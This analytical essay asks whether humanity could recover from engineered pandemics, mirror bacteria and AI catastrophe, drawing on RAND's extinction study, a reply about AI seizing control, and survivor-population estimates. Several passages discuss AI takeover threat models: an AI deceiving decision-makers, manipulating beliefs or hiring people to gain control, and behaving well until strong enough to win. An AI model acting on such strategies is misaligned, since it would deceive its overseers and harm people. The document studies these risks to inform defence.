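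The 38 scientists said nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. Since then, UNESCO's bioethics committee has recommended a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror cells, and two philanthropies, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, have said they will not fund such work, according to ECOticias. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed an international code of conduct and voluntary commitments by scientists and funders, which could prepare the way for stronger action by governments.

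The United States went further in July 2026. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal funding for research that makes biological agents more dangerous in certain ways, including, according to a footnote, the creation of mirror organisms. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy does not stop privately funded work, and doing so would require a new law. It only encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar oversight, and warns that those that don't may be ineligible for federal funding later.

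### How likely extinction is

The Wildfire and Stealth scenarios end in collapse, but Gopal and colleagues do not argue that the collapse would be permanent. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, considered whether disease could cause extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovered. They first acknowledge several reasons for doubt. The disease would have to reach remote populations, infect people with rare genetic resistance, and evade all detection and treatment. Evolution may also work against it, since a disease that kills its victims quickly has less chance to spread. Even one that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave about 800,000 people.

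Millett and Snyder-Beattie counter that disease has come close to wiping out whole populations. Diseases from Europe killed an estimated 86% of the Massachusett people of North America, 95% of the Quiripi-Unquachog and 98% of the Western Abenaki. These peoples had no immunity and often faced several diseases at once. Disease has also driven some amphibian species and one species of Christmas Island rat extinct. No existing human disease combines the greatest known lethality, ease of spread, resistance to treatment and global reach, but each of these exists separately. Millett and Snyder-Beattie think natural evolution is unlikely to combine them but worry that biotechnology might.

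Millett and Snyder-Beattie made three rough estimates. The first comes from an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one. They note that the survey did not correct for who chose to answer, and that nobody had checked whether the participants were good at estimating probabilities.

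The second estimate starts from a risk assessment's estimate that accidents in US research on potential pandemic pathogens have a 0.002% to 0.1% chance of causing a global pandemic each year. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse and multiplied it by four to include research in other countries, which gives 0.016% to 0.8% a year. They then assumed that one in 10,000 such pandemics would be an existential catastrophe, which gives a yearly risk of between 1.6 and 80 in 100 million.

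The third extrapolates from past violence. In records of terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, attacks become about three times rarer for each tenfold rise in deaths. If that pattern held at every scale, about one attack in 70,000 would kill more than five billion people. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed one attack a year and supposed that a tenth of attacks that large would eventually lead to extinction, which gives a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

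| Basis of the estimate | Chance of extinction over about a century | Assumed chance that the disaster would be final |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 survey, engineered pandemics | 2% | Participants judged extinction directly |
| Accidents and misuse in research | 0.00016% to 0.008% | 1 in 10,000 pandemics |
| Past terrorism and war | 0.005% to 0.014% | 1 in 10 biological attacks or wars that kill over five billion |

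The highest figure is more than ten thousand times the lowest. The numbers in the last column matter most for the question of recovery, and they are assumptions. Millett and Snyder-Beattie call the first one "somewhat arbitrary" and intended it to be excessively conservative. Their estimates show how small the overall risk could be if final pandemics were possible but rare. They are not evidence that a pandemic would be final. Millett and Snyder-Beattie also say that figures based on history leave out what they consider the main source of future risk, technology that lets many more people build advanced biological weapons.

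They assumed that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut the risk of extinction from disease by 1%. Because extinction would prevent so many future lives, they concluded that this would cost between about 12 cents and $1,600 for each year of life saved, depending on the estimate.

The philosopher David Thorstad has criticised this work in two ways. First, Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, objects that Millett and Snyder-Beattie ignored every other threat to humanity's survival when they valued preventing extinction. If all threats together gave humanity a 20% chance of extinction in each century, it could expect to last only a few more centuries, and preventing a pandemic would save far fewer future lives. The cost estimate based on research accidents would then rise to between $12,500 and $625,000 per year of life saved. At a total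 risk of 1% a century, it would hardly change. This is a strong objection to their spending argument, but it does not affect how likely a pandemic is to be final.

Thorstad also argues that the estimates have little support. *Exaggerating the risks (Part 13)* (Thorstad, 2023) extends this criticism to the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics by 2100 at 1 in 30. Thorstad finds that Ord mostly lists laboratory leaks, past weapons programmes and groups that wanted to kill on a large scale. These show that accidents happen and that a few people have terrible motives, but not that anyone could make a pathogen capable of ending civilisation. Thorstad quotes a weapons expert's view that the Soviet biological weapons programme spent 20 years without producing a weapon that would have changed the outcome of a battle. He also notes that a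 thousand-page report on the risks of pathogen research modelled at most 80 million deaths.

Readers replied that Thorstad's evidence was about the wrong period. One pointed out that amateur biology in 2085 may be far more dangerous than it was in 2023, and that there can't be any empirical evidence about it yet. That is fair, but it only shows that a high risk is possible. Thorstad seems right that nobody has justified a figure like 1 in 30. But a scenario has to meet a much lower standard to count as the worst realistic outcome, and his objections don't rule out a pandemic that causes a worldwide collapse. Whether such a collapse would be final depends mainly on whether the survivors could rebuild.

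If a pathogen could end civilisation, the probability of its release would also have to stay very low at every laboratory that held it, for as long as it existed, because humanity might not recover from a single failure. Gopal and colleagues estimate that if a state weapons programme worked with a Wildfire pathogen, the yearly chance of an accidental pandemic would mostly be a single-digit percentage. At 2% a year, an accident would be more likely than not within 35 years.

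### How much AI adds to the danger

AI could let more people attempt an attack and help those already capable of one do something worse. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who worries about both. He thinks there may be many people who would kill millions if it were easy, and that sooner or later one of them would do it. Transformer says such warnings rest on limited evidence, since no attack of this kind has happened, and that well-informed people still disagree about how worried to be.

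Researchers have mostly studied whether AI helps beginners. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) reviewed the research up to the end of that year and found much of it speculative or weak in its methods. The paper concluded that the language models and biological design tools of the time did not pose an immediate risk.

*Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic* describes a later randomised trial that tested the question directly. Some participants worked through a series of laboratory tasks with help from AI models whose safety filters the researchers had switched off, while others had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also be due to chance. Both groups rated YouTube the most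 helpful resource.

The trial suggests that a lack of practical skill still stopped most beginners. But so few people in either group finished that it could have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and AI models have improved since. The trial also provides little evidence about the worst outcomes. No existing disease has the combination of properties they would require, so experts would first have to create one. Beginners would become important later, if the experts' knowledge spread.

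Kevin Esvelt, one of Gopal's co-authors, forecast in an earlier paper, *Delay, Detect, Defend*, that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would be able to get the information they needed to cause new pandemics single-handedly. His forecast was about access to information, and the trial is a reminder that people also need to be able to use it.

Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, a biosecurity researcher at a British think tank, argue that AI companies concentrate too much on a "lone wolf virus terrorist". Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* as saying that this leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". This gap seems important for the question of recovery. A state already has trained scientists and laboratories, so it would gain little from the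 kind of help the trial measured, but it might gain a great deal from AI that could do original research. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found no evidence that any state had tried to make a weapon that could threaten all of humanity, though they thought a state might be tempted to make one as a deterrent.

The US government has so far chosen to watch AI's contribution to the danger rather than restrict it. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 policy mentions AI risks but does not ban the use of AI in dangerous biological projects. The White House science office will convene a group to monitor developments where AI and biology meet. The policy bans funding once somebody proposes to make a new biological agent, but it still allows purely computational research, including the design of such agents, unless the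 research involves a country or organisation that the government has listed as a concern.

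## The view that humanity would probably survive the worst case in every domain

More than eight billion people live on Earth, in places as different as Lagos and the Arctic coast, and they rely on different foods, water supplies and amounts of machinery. A disaster would have to overwhelm all of them to leave humanity without another chance. Some people doubt that any of the three dangers could do this, so they expect humanity to survive even the worst cases, however terrible. On their view, humanity will have several tries at handling these dangers, and a failure would do great harm but would not be final.

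The argument is easiest to make for a cyberattack. An attack on computers would leave crops, most buildings and engineers' knowledge intact, and people who never had reliable electricity would lose less if it failed. A pandemic would kill people directly, but an ordinary disease spreads only where people meet, and those who cut themselves off early enough would escape it. Escaped AI agents need electricity and working data centres, so if they damaged society badly enough, they would shut down the machines they ran on.

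### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In May 2025 the research organisation RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, by Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon. Vermeer, a physical scientist who was sceptical of AI doom, proposed the project and explained it to general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team hypothesised that humans are too adaptable, plentiful and dispersed for anyone to describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to disprove this.

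They took three dangers commonly regarded as existential (nuclear war, pathogens and climate change) and worked out how an AI might exploit each one. They asked only whether an AI could succeed, not whether it would try. A scenario had to kill everyone, so the collapse of society did not count. They had no separate scenario for an attack on power grids.

The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. The team considered three ways AI could lead to their use. A government might give AI a part in launch decisions, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might gain control of the weapons without authorisation. Even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, Vermeer thinks some people would survive. Humans are too spread out for the explosions to reach them all, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the usable farmland. The fires would also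 produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

The team came to a different conclusion about pathogens. In Scientific American, Vermeer calls pandemics a plausible extinction threat. He thinks even a disease that killed 99.99% of people would not cause extinction, because a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. However, the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to 100% lethality, and that an AI could make sure it reached the whole world quickly. The main obstacle was that some communities would inevitably isolate themselves from a disease that threatened the species, and the AI would have to infect them or kill them in some other way.

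The full report is more cautious than the article. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) quotes the authors as saying that they could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but "cannot rule out the possibility". That is enough for extinction to count as a worst realistic outcome. In RAND's scenario, however, the disease alone does not kill everyone. Isolated communities would survive unless an AI kept pursuing them after most people had died. The study therefore gives some support to the idea that a pandemic alone would leave survivors, but little reassurance about a pandemic started by a hostile AI.

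The third scenario came closest to refuting the hypothesis. Even if AI accelerated ordinary global warming, people could still live somewhere, if only near the poles. But some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer estimates that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the weight of plastic that people make each year, could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The report calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but expresses uncertainty about what AI would contribute. Anyone attempting it would have to produce the gases on an enormous scale and hide the production from international monitors.

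The study is therefore less reassuring than its initial hypothesis. The hypothesis held up in one scenario, may have failed in another, and remained unsettled for pathogens, the only one of the three that this report also covers. The word "conclusively" also made the hypothesis easy to defend, since a scenario could be quite likely to kill everyone without being certain to. Humanity's long survival doesn't prove much either. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out that the Earth has been through cataclysms that might wipe out humans if they happened now.

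The study concludes more firmly that none of its scenarios could cause extinction by accident. It concludes that an actor would have to intend extinction and overcome major constraints. That may be true of those scenarios, but it is harder to apply to mirror bacteria, which could spread through soil and crops whatever their makers intended.

### What an AI would need

RAND's authors identified four things that an AI would need in order to cause extinction in any of the scenarios:

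1. the objective of causing human extinction;
2. control over the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
3. the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help and do not notice in time;
4. the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it.

They concluded that an AI lacking any one of these would fail. The fourth is especially relevant to escaped agents, because power stations and data centres would stop as people died, and the AI would probably stop with them before it could reach the last communities. This obstacle lasts only as long as AI depends on human workers, and robots that could run a power station and repair one another would remove it.

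The first requirement is open to dispute. In *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky imagines several superintelligences that bargain with one another and have no reason to spare the Earth or its sunlight. People would die because the AIs took those resources, even though none of them had extinction as a goal. RAND could answer that such AIs would still have to target isolated communities deliberately. That seems right if they used a pathogen, but not if they made the planet uninhabitable.

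Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. In September, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. They would first have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Several of these match RAND's second and third requirements. Axios also noted that some AI agents had recently acted maliciously on their own, and models have improved since then, so the report's judgement may not hold for long.

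Vermeer rejects halting AI development because people value its benefits and the danger is highly uncertain. He recommends measures that would help whether or not AI caused the catastrophe, such as fewer nuclear weapons, limits on the most potent greenhouse gases and better monitoring for pandemics. He also supports research on AI safety, since it would reduce smaller and more certain harms too. In a later study, described in Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), RAND called AI-enabled bioweapons potentially catastrophic but manageable if governments, scientists, health agencies and technology companies develop suitable safeguards.

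### The reply that an AI would take control first

A month after RAND's study, the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, published a reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*. It objected that RAND had given no reason why a future AI would confine itself to three kinds of weapon, and had in effect tried to predict the plans of something much cleverer than its own researchers. Its main criticism was that RAND had assumed the wrong order of events. It argued that those who seize power seldom begin by killing everyone, and instead show enough strength that further resistance looks pointless.

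Its example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered, so the Observatory calculates that taking control required killing about 0.01% of the population. An AI might need even less violence if it could manipulate people's beliefs, or steal money and hire people. Once in control, it could cause human extinction by any means and at any speed it chose. A defender of this argument added in the discussion below the post that the AI would have billions of years to do so.

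RAND considered isolated communities and the need for human maintainers the most serious obstacles to an AI causing extinction with a pathogen. An AI that already ruled the world could force people to keep the power stations running until machines were ready to take over the work, and it could search for remote settlements for centuries. These two obstacles would then delay extinction without preventing it.

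But the Observatory's reply also changes RAND's question, which was what an AI could do to people who were still running the world. The Observatory starts from the point where they have stopped running it. Showing that an AI could get that far is the harder part of the argument, and the evidence offered for it is mostly analogy. Germany had an army inside the Netherlands when the Dutch surrendered, and an AI would need comparable force or a threat that people believed. The 0.01% also leaves out everyone who died in the four days of fighting before the bombing. One commenter asked for a single concrete strategy and argued that even a rogue superintelligence would have a limited set of tools. The Observatory had already conceded that its scenario was speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

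The Observatory's question is better for judging whether humanity could recover. People living under an AI's permanent control would count as survivors by RAND's standard, so a takeover could be irreversible even if RAND is right that extinction is difficult to cause. This reply does not apply to a pandemic or a blackout in which nobody takes control.

### What smaller failures could teach

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims that people intend), argued in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that people might be well prepared for the first critical try. He accepts that alignment has to work on that try, but he rejects the further claim that nobody can learn about alignment from earlier failures. He says Yudkowsky often blurs the two claims. Christiano still doesn't expect humanity to survive every worst case. He thinks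 powerful AI systems have a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, and that this is much likelier than humanity destroying itself with physical technologies.

Christiano gives several reasons to expect useful lessons. Researchers can already produce small-scale versions of alignment failures and study them. Developers train AI continuously as its abilities grow, so they would not have to apply a method developed on a very weak system directly to a very strong one. Slightly less capable AIs should exist before any AI that could overpower humanity. An AI would find it hard to hide its abilities all that time, because training favours systems that do impressive work. By the time AI can double the speed of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research.

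The moon landing shows that this kind of preparation can work. Carlsmith cites it in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), noting that people sometimes get complex technology right the first time by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough for the lessons to carry over. With AI, the practice might include catching a system in a failed takeover attempt.

Sam Marks accepts that there will be critical tries, but argues in the discussion below *Irretrievability* that work done beforehand with weaker AIs can make catastrophe substantially less likely. This work includes research on aligning and controlling AI, building better defences for the rest of society, and getting the weaker AIs to do as much of the research as possible. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems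 resemble the next ones. Marks expects people to go through this process only a limited number of times, until there is either a catastrophe or a handover to AIs that can manage the problem from then on. Another commenter doubts that a handover would end the danger, since AIs would keep building successors and every generation would have to do so safely.

People also have to act on what they learn. Christiano expects companies to be able to sell useful AI without solving alignment, so commercial failure would not force them to solve it. In 2019 he thought humanity had about an even chance of responding adequately to a new problem with very high stakes, and COVID-19 made him less confident.

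Writers on AI safety call a failure that alarms people without ruining them a "warning shot", and they disagree about how useful one would be. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that such failures have become more plausible because AI systems can be brilliant at some tasks and poor at others, so a system might overestimate itself and attempt something it could not finish. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* replies that such an attempt would look amateurish, even adorable, like a small child threatening to kill someone. People could take it as a narrow escape or as evidence that there was nothing to fear.

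### A war made of survivable battles

Yudkowsky argues that a series of survivable failures can still add up to one that nobody survives, though he denies having said that people must work everything out from theory. A shoe company can redesign its shoe many times, but it is finished when the money runs out. France's defeat in 1940 followed the same pattern. France had studied the previous war carefully, and he thinks the Maginot forts would easily have held in that war, but experience had made French generals confident in beliefs that were no longer true.

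Yudkowsky uses the Mars Observer, an $813 million NASA probe, as an example of lessons that do not carry over. NASA lost contact with it 330 days after its launch in September 1992, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the pipes over eleven months, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience of earlier probes and understood the physics very well, but no test on Earth could fully reproduce eleven months of slow leakage without gravity. Yudkowsky thinks the step from weak AI to superintelligence is far bigger than the step from a test chamber to space, and that people understand AI much less well than NASA understood its probe.

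An AI being tested may also know what is at stake. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether they can be trusted with a billion, because a clever thief would return the ten. Similarly, an AI that reasoned correctly would know when it was too weak to win, and might behave well until that changed.

These arguments show that small failures do not guarantee a safe final attempt, but they leave open how much people would learn, and on this question Yudkowsky's critics have the better of the exchange. Marks wrote that the disagreement is about quantity and that the essay had not changed his estimate. One of Yudkowsky's defenders compared the situation to that of a painter who needs to know whether this month's sales will cover the rent, and who is not helped by a reminder that sales bring in money. That is a fair point against anyone who thinks experiments are bound to be enough, but nobody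 in the discussion gave figures that would show whether they are.

### Blackouts and escapes of weak agents

The hopeful side of this argument applies well to attacks on power grids. Operators can learn from outages of many sizes, the engineers who investigate them usually survive them, and other regions still have electricity. RAND's reasoning about isolated communities is stronger for power cuts than for disease, because a power cut cannot spread to a village without electricity.

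Yudkowsky's argument is still a reason not to rely on experience of short outages. Some problems appear only with time, as the fault in the Mars Observer did. A country that copes well with a two-day blackout might face quite different problems in the third month, after fuel and spare parts had run out. Even so, a country that lost this contest would have no occupier to stop it from rebuilding. If the attackers kept coming back, its engineers could study each attack and other countries could send help, unless the outage had disabled those countries too.

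Humanity could survive an escape of weak agents almost by definition, because such agents would have no decisive strategic advantage. They would also need people to keep their computers running, so they would not meet RAND's fourth requirement. Defenders would learn how fast the copies spread, where they ran and how long it took to remove them, which should help against later agents of similar ability.

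They would learn less about how a stronger system would behave, especially if the weak agents had held back because they knew they could not win. Marks's conditions suggest that the experience would be most useful if the next systems were similar to the ones that escaped and people had time to change their defences before those systems arrived. If a developer released a much more capable model a few weeks later, people could recover fully from the escape and still be unprepared for the new model.

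## Whether the survivors of a pandemic could rebuild

A pandemic would kill people without destroying dams, tractors, libraries or hospitals, so the survivors would start with far more than the survivors of a nuclear war that killed as many. But too few of them might know how to use it all.

### What three death tolls would leave

*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, a RAND study (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), estimates that about 16 million of the 340 million people in the United States are "vital workers", who keep food, water, power and other essential services going. The table applies three death rates to those figures and to a world population of about 8.3 billion, assuming that the disease kills the same share of people in every country and occupation.

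| | 30% die | 90% die | 99.99% die |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths worldwide | 2.5 billion | 7.5 billion | 8.3 billion |
| Survivors worldwide | 5.8 billion | 830 million | 830,000 |
| Survivors in the United States | 238 million | 34 million | 34,000 |
| Vital workers left in the United States | 11.2 million | 1.6 million | 1,600 |
| Survivors of a trade with 100,000 members worldwide | 70,000 | 10,000 | 10 |

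If a pandemic killed 30% of people, the world's population would fall to its mid-1990s level. Farmers would have fewer people to feed and could stop farming their worst land. Power companies would lose almost a third of their staff, but demand for electricity would fall too. Medicine would probably suffer most, because hospitals would lose staff just as they had to treat far more patients. Most countries could probably still provide food, electricity and medical care, as long as the workers did not all fall ill in the same few weeks and the healthy ones came to work.

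If 90% died, the world would have about as many people as it did in the second half of the eighteenth century. They would have plenty of good land and, at first, machinery to farm it. But 1.6 million vital workers probably could not run a power grid built for 340 million people, and might have to concentrate on a few power plants that needed little attention. Luisa Rodriguez, who has studied how people might survive the collapse of civilisation, notes that without staff the power would fail within a day in some places, while a plant as robust as the Hoover Dam could in theory run for several years. Most medicines in pharmacies would expire within one to ten years, and making more would require a working chemical industry.

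If a pandemic killed 99.99% of people, about as many would survive worldwide as now live in San Francisco. A trade with 100,000 members would be left with ten, who would probably live on different continents and never hear of one another. Stored petrol spoils after about five years and diesel after about ten, so people would soon be farming by hand or with animals. They could get some electricity from scavenged generators and solar panels, but they would be unlikely to make any modern medicines.

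Deaths in a real pandemic would be spread much less evenly. New Zealand has more than five million people, over six times the number of survivors in the last column. If New Zealand alone closed its borders in time, the worldwide death toll could not reach 99.99%.

### Three cases of collapse

Rodriguez asked whether a collapse of civilisation would lead fairly directly to human extinction, within about a generation. She defines collapse as nearly all the world's critical systems, including industrial farming, power, transport and effective government, producing little or nothing for more than six months. She considered three catastrophes, starting from a population of eight billion.

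| Share who die | Survivors | Other damage | Example | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | A limited pandemic | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling, and about 55% of stored supplies lost | A large nuclear war | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure and temporary cooling | A war with nuclear and biological weapons | Fairly unlikely |

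She thinks extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, even without damage to infrastructure or the climate. She spent only a few hours on most of the questions and calls the work a first step.

The last case includes damage that a pandemic would not cause. Survivors of a disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would have intact buildings and a normal climate, so her estimate may be too pessimistic for a pandemic alone. However, they might be too afraid of infection to go near one another, which she names as one of her main uncertainties.

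**Stored food.** By her rough calculation, the food left after a collapse would feed billions of people for only a few months to a year. She expects many survivors to die fighting over it, and the rest could then live on what remained for one to ten years. With only 800,000 people, even the scarcest supplies would in theory last 50 years, so they would spoil before they ran out. The survivors would use this time to learn to farm, fish and hunt. Between one and two billion people are already subsistence farmers, and she expects at least a tenth of those alive after the mildest catastrophe to be able to carry on.

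Rodriguez's prediction about fighting among the survivors is the most disputed part of her analysis. If half of humanity died and civilisation then collapsed, she thinks fighting might reduce the four billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million. One commenter strongly disagreed, arguing that half as many people would need half as much food and could keep the best half of the farms, oil wells and power stations running. They would also have the crops already in the fields and about a billion cattle. Another commenter replied that workers would probably stay at home if a disease was on course to kill half the population, and that soldiers probably couldn't replace them, a question the commenter had looked into. Rodriguez herself doubts that civilisation would collapse everywhere. Her doubt seems right for a disease that has already passed, but the second commenter's point applies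 while it is still spreading.

Well-equipped European explorers have starved or died of disease in places where local people lived comfortably. The Franklin expedition, for example, perished in the Arctic because its members did not know how the Inuit hunted. Rodriguez checked a popular survival handbook and found almost all the knowledge that would have saved several such expeditions. Pandemic survivors would also have knives, lighters and plastic sheeting, so they would not need to master the hardest skills.

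**Scattered groups.** A drought or a flood might destroy one group of survivors without affecting a group on another continent. If there are *n* groups, each has a probability *p* of dying out, and their fates are independent, then the chance that all of them die out is:

*p*^*n*

If 800,000 survivors live in 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of extinction is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. If they live in 80 groups of 10,000 instead, the chance is 45%. Rodriguez thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups of that size. At 90%, the highest figure she considers reasonable, the chance of extinction is about 1 in 5,000.

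She acknowledges that these results depend on the groups being independent. After a pandemic, they might all face the same threat. If there were a 5% chance that the pathogen persisted everywhere and eventually killed every group, the chance of extinction would be at least 5%, no matter how many groups there were. This is a bigger concern with mirror bacteria than with ordinary human diseases, which would probably die out among small, isolated groups.

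### How few people would be enough

Rodriguez estimates that the smallest population with enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth is 100 to 1,000 people, if there were enough of each sex. A smaller group would have more inherited disease but would not necessarily die out. She points out that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. But those 350 could trade with the much larger populations around them, so their survival is better evidence about genetics than about whether so few people could feed and defend themselves alone.

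Small groups might also join together. If 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten spread evenly over the world's land, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. For bands of 100, the area would be about the size of the San Francisco Bay Area. Rodriguez thinks bands would meet sooner than if they were spread evenly, because people would go to cities for supplies and follow roads and rivers. They could also light fires on high ground or repair a radio.

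A thousand people could keep humanity going for centuries without ever being able to make a light bulb. To recover, survivors would also need enough spare food to support miners, toolmakers, teachers and doctors, and enough people to fill all those jobs. Being scattered would protect them from a single local disaster but would make recovery harder, because ten engineers could do much more together in one town than spread across five continents.

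After the worst pandemic, population growth would limit how fast survivors could rebuild. If 830,000 people increased by 1% a year, they would need about 250 years to reach ten million, roughly the population of Great Britain in 1800. At 0.1% a year, which is closer to the average before industrialisation, it would take about 2,500 years. Everyone who had worked in a factory would have died long before either date. After a pandemic that killed 90% of people, there would be enough survivors for an industrial economy from the start, and they would mainly need to organise themselves and repair their equipment.

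Rodriguez estimates the chance of extinction. She deliberately leaves out whether survivors could rebuild, including the possibility that humanity would stagnate indefinitely or fall under a permanent tyranny. One commenter had always worried more about those outcomes than about extinction, and so found her conclusions only partly reassuring.

### What could stop industry from returning

Survivors could lose skills they did not need every day. A manual can explain how a turbine works, but technicians also learn from practice and from one another, and they depend on parts that other specialists make. If nobody ran a turbine for 60 years, the next people to try would have only the manual and a rusty machine. Farming could also suffer. A commenter under Rodriguez's analysis reports that some people think modern crop varieties would yield less than traditional ones without artificial fertiliser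 and pesticides. The same commenter warns that starving people might hunt the most useful animals to extinction before the human population fell to a level the land could support.

Fuel is another difficulty. The first industrial societies used coal and oil that lay close to the surface, and people have since burned much of it. Many of the remaining deposits are deep underground or under the sea, and extracting them requires machines that need fuel. Survivors who had lost those machines might be unable to industrialize as Britain did in the eighteenth century.

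The objection that survivors would lack easy fuel is stronger for oil than for coal, since some large coal mines are still open pits. It also matters much less if the oil wells keep running. After a pandemic that killed half of humanity, the survivors would have twice as much fuel per person and could run only the half of the wells that are easiest to operate. They would also find huge amounts of refined metal in buildings and vehicles, whereas people in 1750 had to mine and smelt theirs. Rivers and wood could supply some energy too. Nobody has tried to build an industrial economy this way, so it is hard to say whether a shortage of easy fuel would prevent recovery or only delay it.

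The most worrying case is therefore a long interruption. If even a few regions kept running, people there could train new workers and send out parts and fuel. If every region lost its industry for several generations, the survivors would have to start again with worse fuel deposits than their ancestors had, although they would also have better books.

### The Black Death

The Black Death reached Europe in 1347. The usual estimate, given in the Genetic Literacy Project's *The threat of biological conflict is rising. Are we prepared?* (2024), is that it killed one European in three. Some historians put the toll as high as 60%, and it varied widely between regions. On either estimate, the Black Death is the best historical test of what a very deadly pandemic does to a complex society.

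Population recovered slowly, partly because the plague kept coming back. England probably did not return to its population of the 1340s until the seventeenth century. Its institutions did much better. The government was still functioning in June 1349, during the plague, when it ordered that wages stay at their old level. Parliament reinforced the order in 1351. The survivors had more land each, and food production per person held up.

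So a society can keep its institutions even if its population takes more than 250 years to recover. This is encouraging for a modern pandemic with a similar death rate, but two differences weaken the comparison.

A medieval village that lost half its people still had farmers, seed and a well. Patel and colleagues explain that a modern American's food depends on much more. Farmers need fertiliser, and fertiliser factories need electricity. Power stations need fuel delivered by pipeline or vehicle, and transport depends on telecommunications and policing. If too many workers in any of these sectors stayed away from work, the others would soon struggle too.

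Efficiency can make such systems more fragile. Rodriguez describes an experiment in which participants ran imaginary power companies, each supplying ten cities. Some could move spare electricity between cities, which let them keep less in reserve. In simulations, their companies were 35 times as likely to fail in all ten cities at once. One expert told Rodriguez that some specialists think the economy would collapse if 40% of people died or stopped working, but she could not find a published source. *A 10% Lethal Synthetic Virus Could Cause Societal Collapse* (2024) goes much further, arguing that a virus killing a tenth of those it infected could return society to a pre-industrial state. Its historical examples don't support this very well. One is the Antonine Plague, from which Rome recovered in the short term.

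The other difference is scale, since recorded history has no example of 90% of the whole world dying. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, an analysis of epidemics since 1500, finds that the worst year was 1520, when disease killed about 10% of humanity, mostly in the Americas. That figure is uncertain because it was reached by assuming that records from the period captured only about 6% of epidemic deaths and multiplying the recorded toll accordingly. Extrapolating from past epidemics, the analysis puts the yearly chance of extinction anywhere from about 1 in 1,200 to practically zero, depending on how many of the worst years it uses, so the historical record cannot settle how likely extinction is.

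### Keeping vital workers alive

The survivors would have much less to rebuild if essential services never stopped. Patel and colleagues calculated what it would take to protect the United States from three hypothetical pathogens that kill everyone they infect. They are not confident that such pathogens are biologically possible, but they chose extreme cases so that the same defences would also work against milder ones. They aimed to keep at least half of the vital workers healthy, a threshold they call arbitrary.

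The "fast" pathogen resembles the one in the Wildfire scenario. Patel and colleagues assume that the country locks down as soon as someone dies, and that infections then double every 3.43 days. Starting from one infected person, the time until half of the 16 million vital workers have caught it is:

3.43 × log₂(8,000,000) ≈ 79 days

Even a vaccine that met the government's 130-day target would come too late. The "silent" pathogen resembles the one in the Stealth scenario. People take no precautions because nobody looks ill, so infections double every 1.6 days and half the population is infected by day 44. The "saturating" pathogen multiplies outdoors, as mirror bacteria might, until it fills the air, water and soil.

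| Pathogen | Main defences | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 million reusable respirators and 10 million portable air cleaners | $1.8 billion to buy within a year, or $900 million over three to five years |
| Silent | The same equipment, plus daily genetic sequencing of nasal swabs and of wastewater from aircraft | About $260 million more each year |
| Saturating | Sealed shelters with filtered air for everyone, and protective suits for people who go outside | No total; the first six months of research would cost tens of millions |

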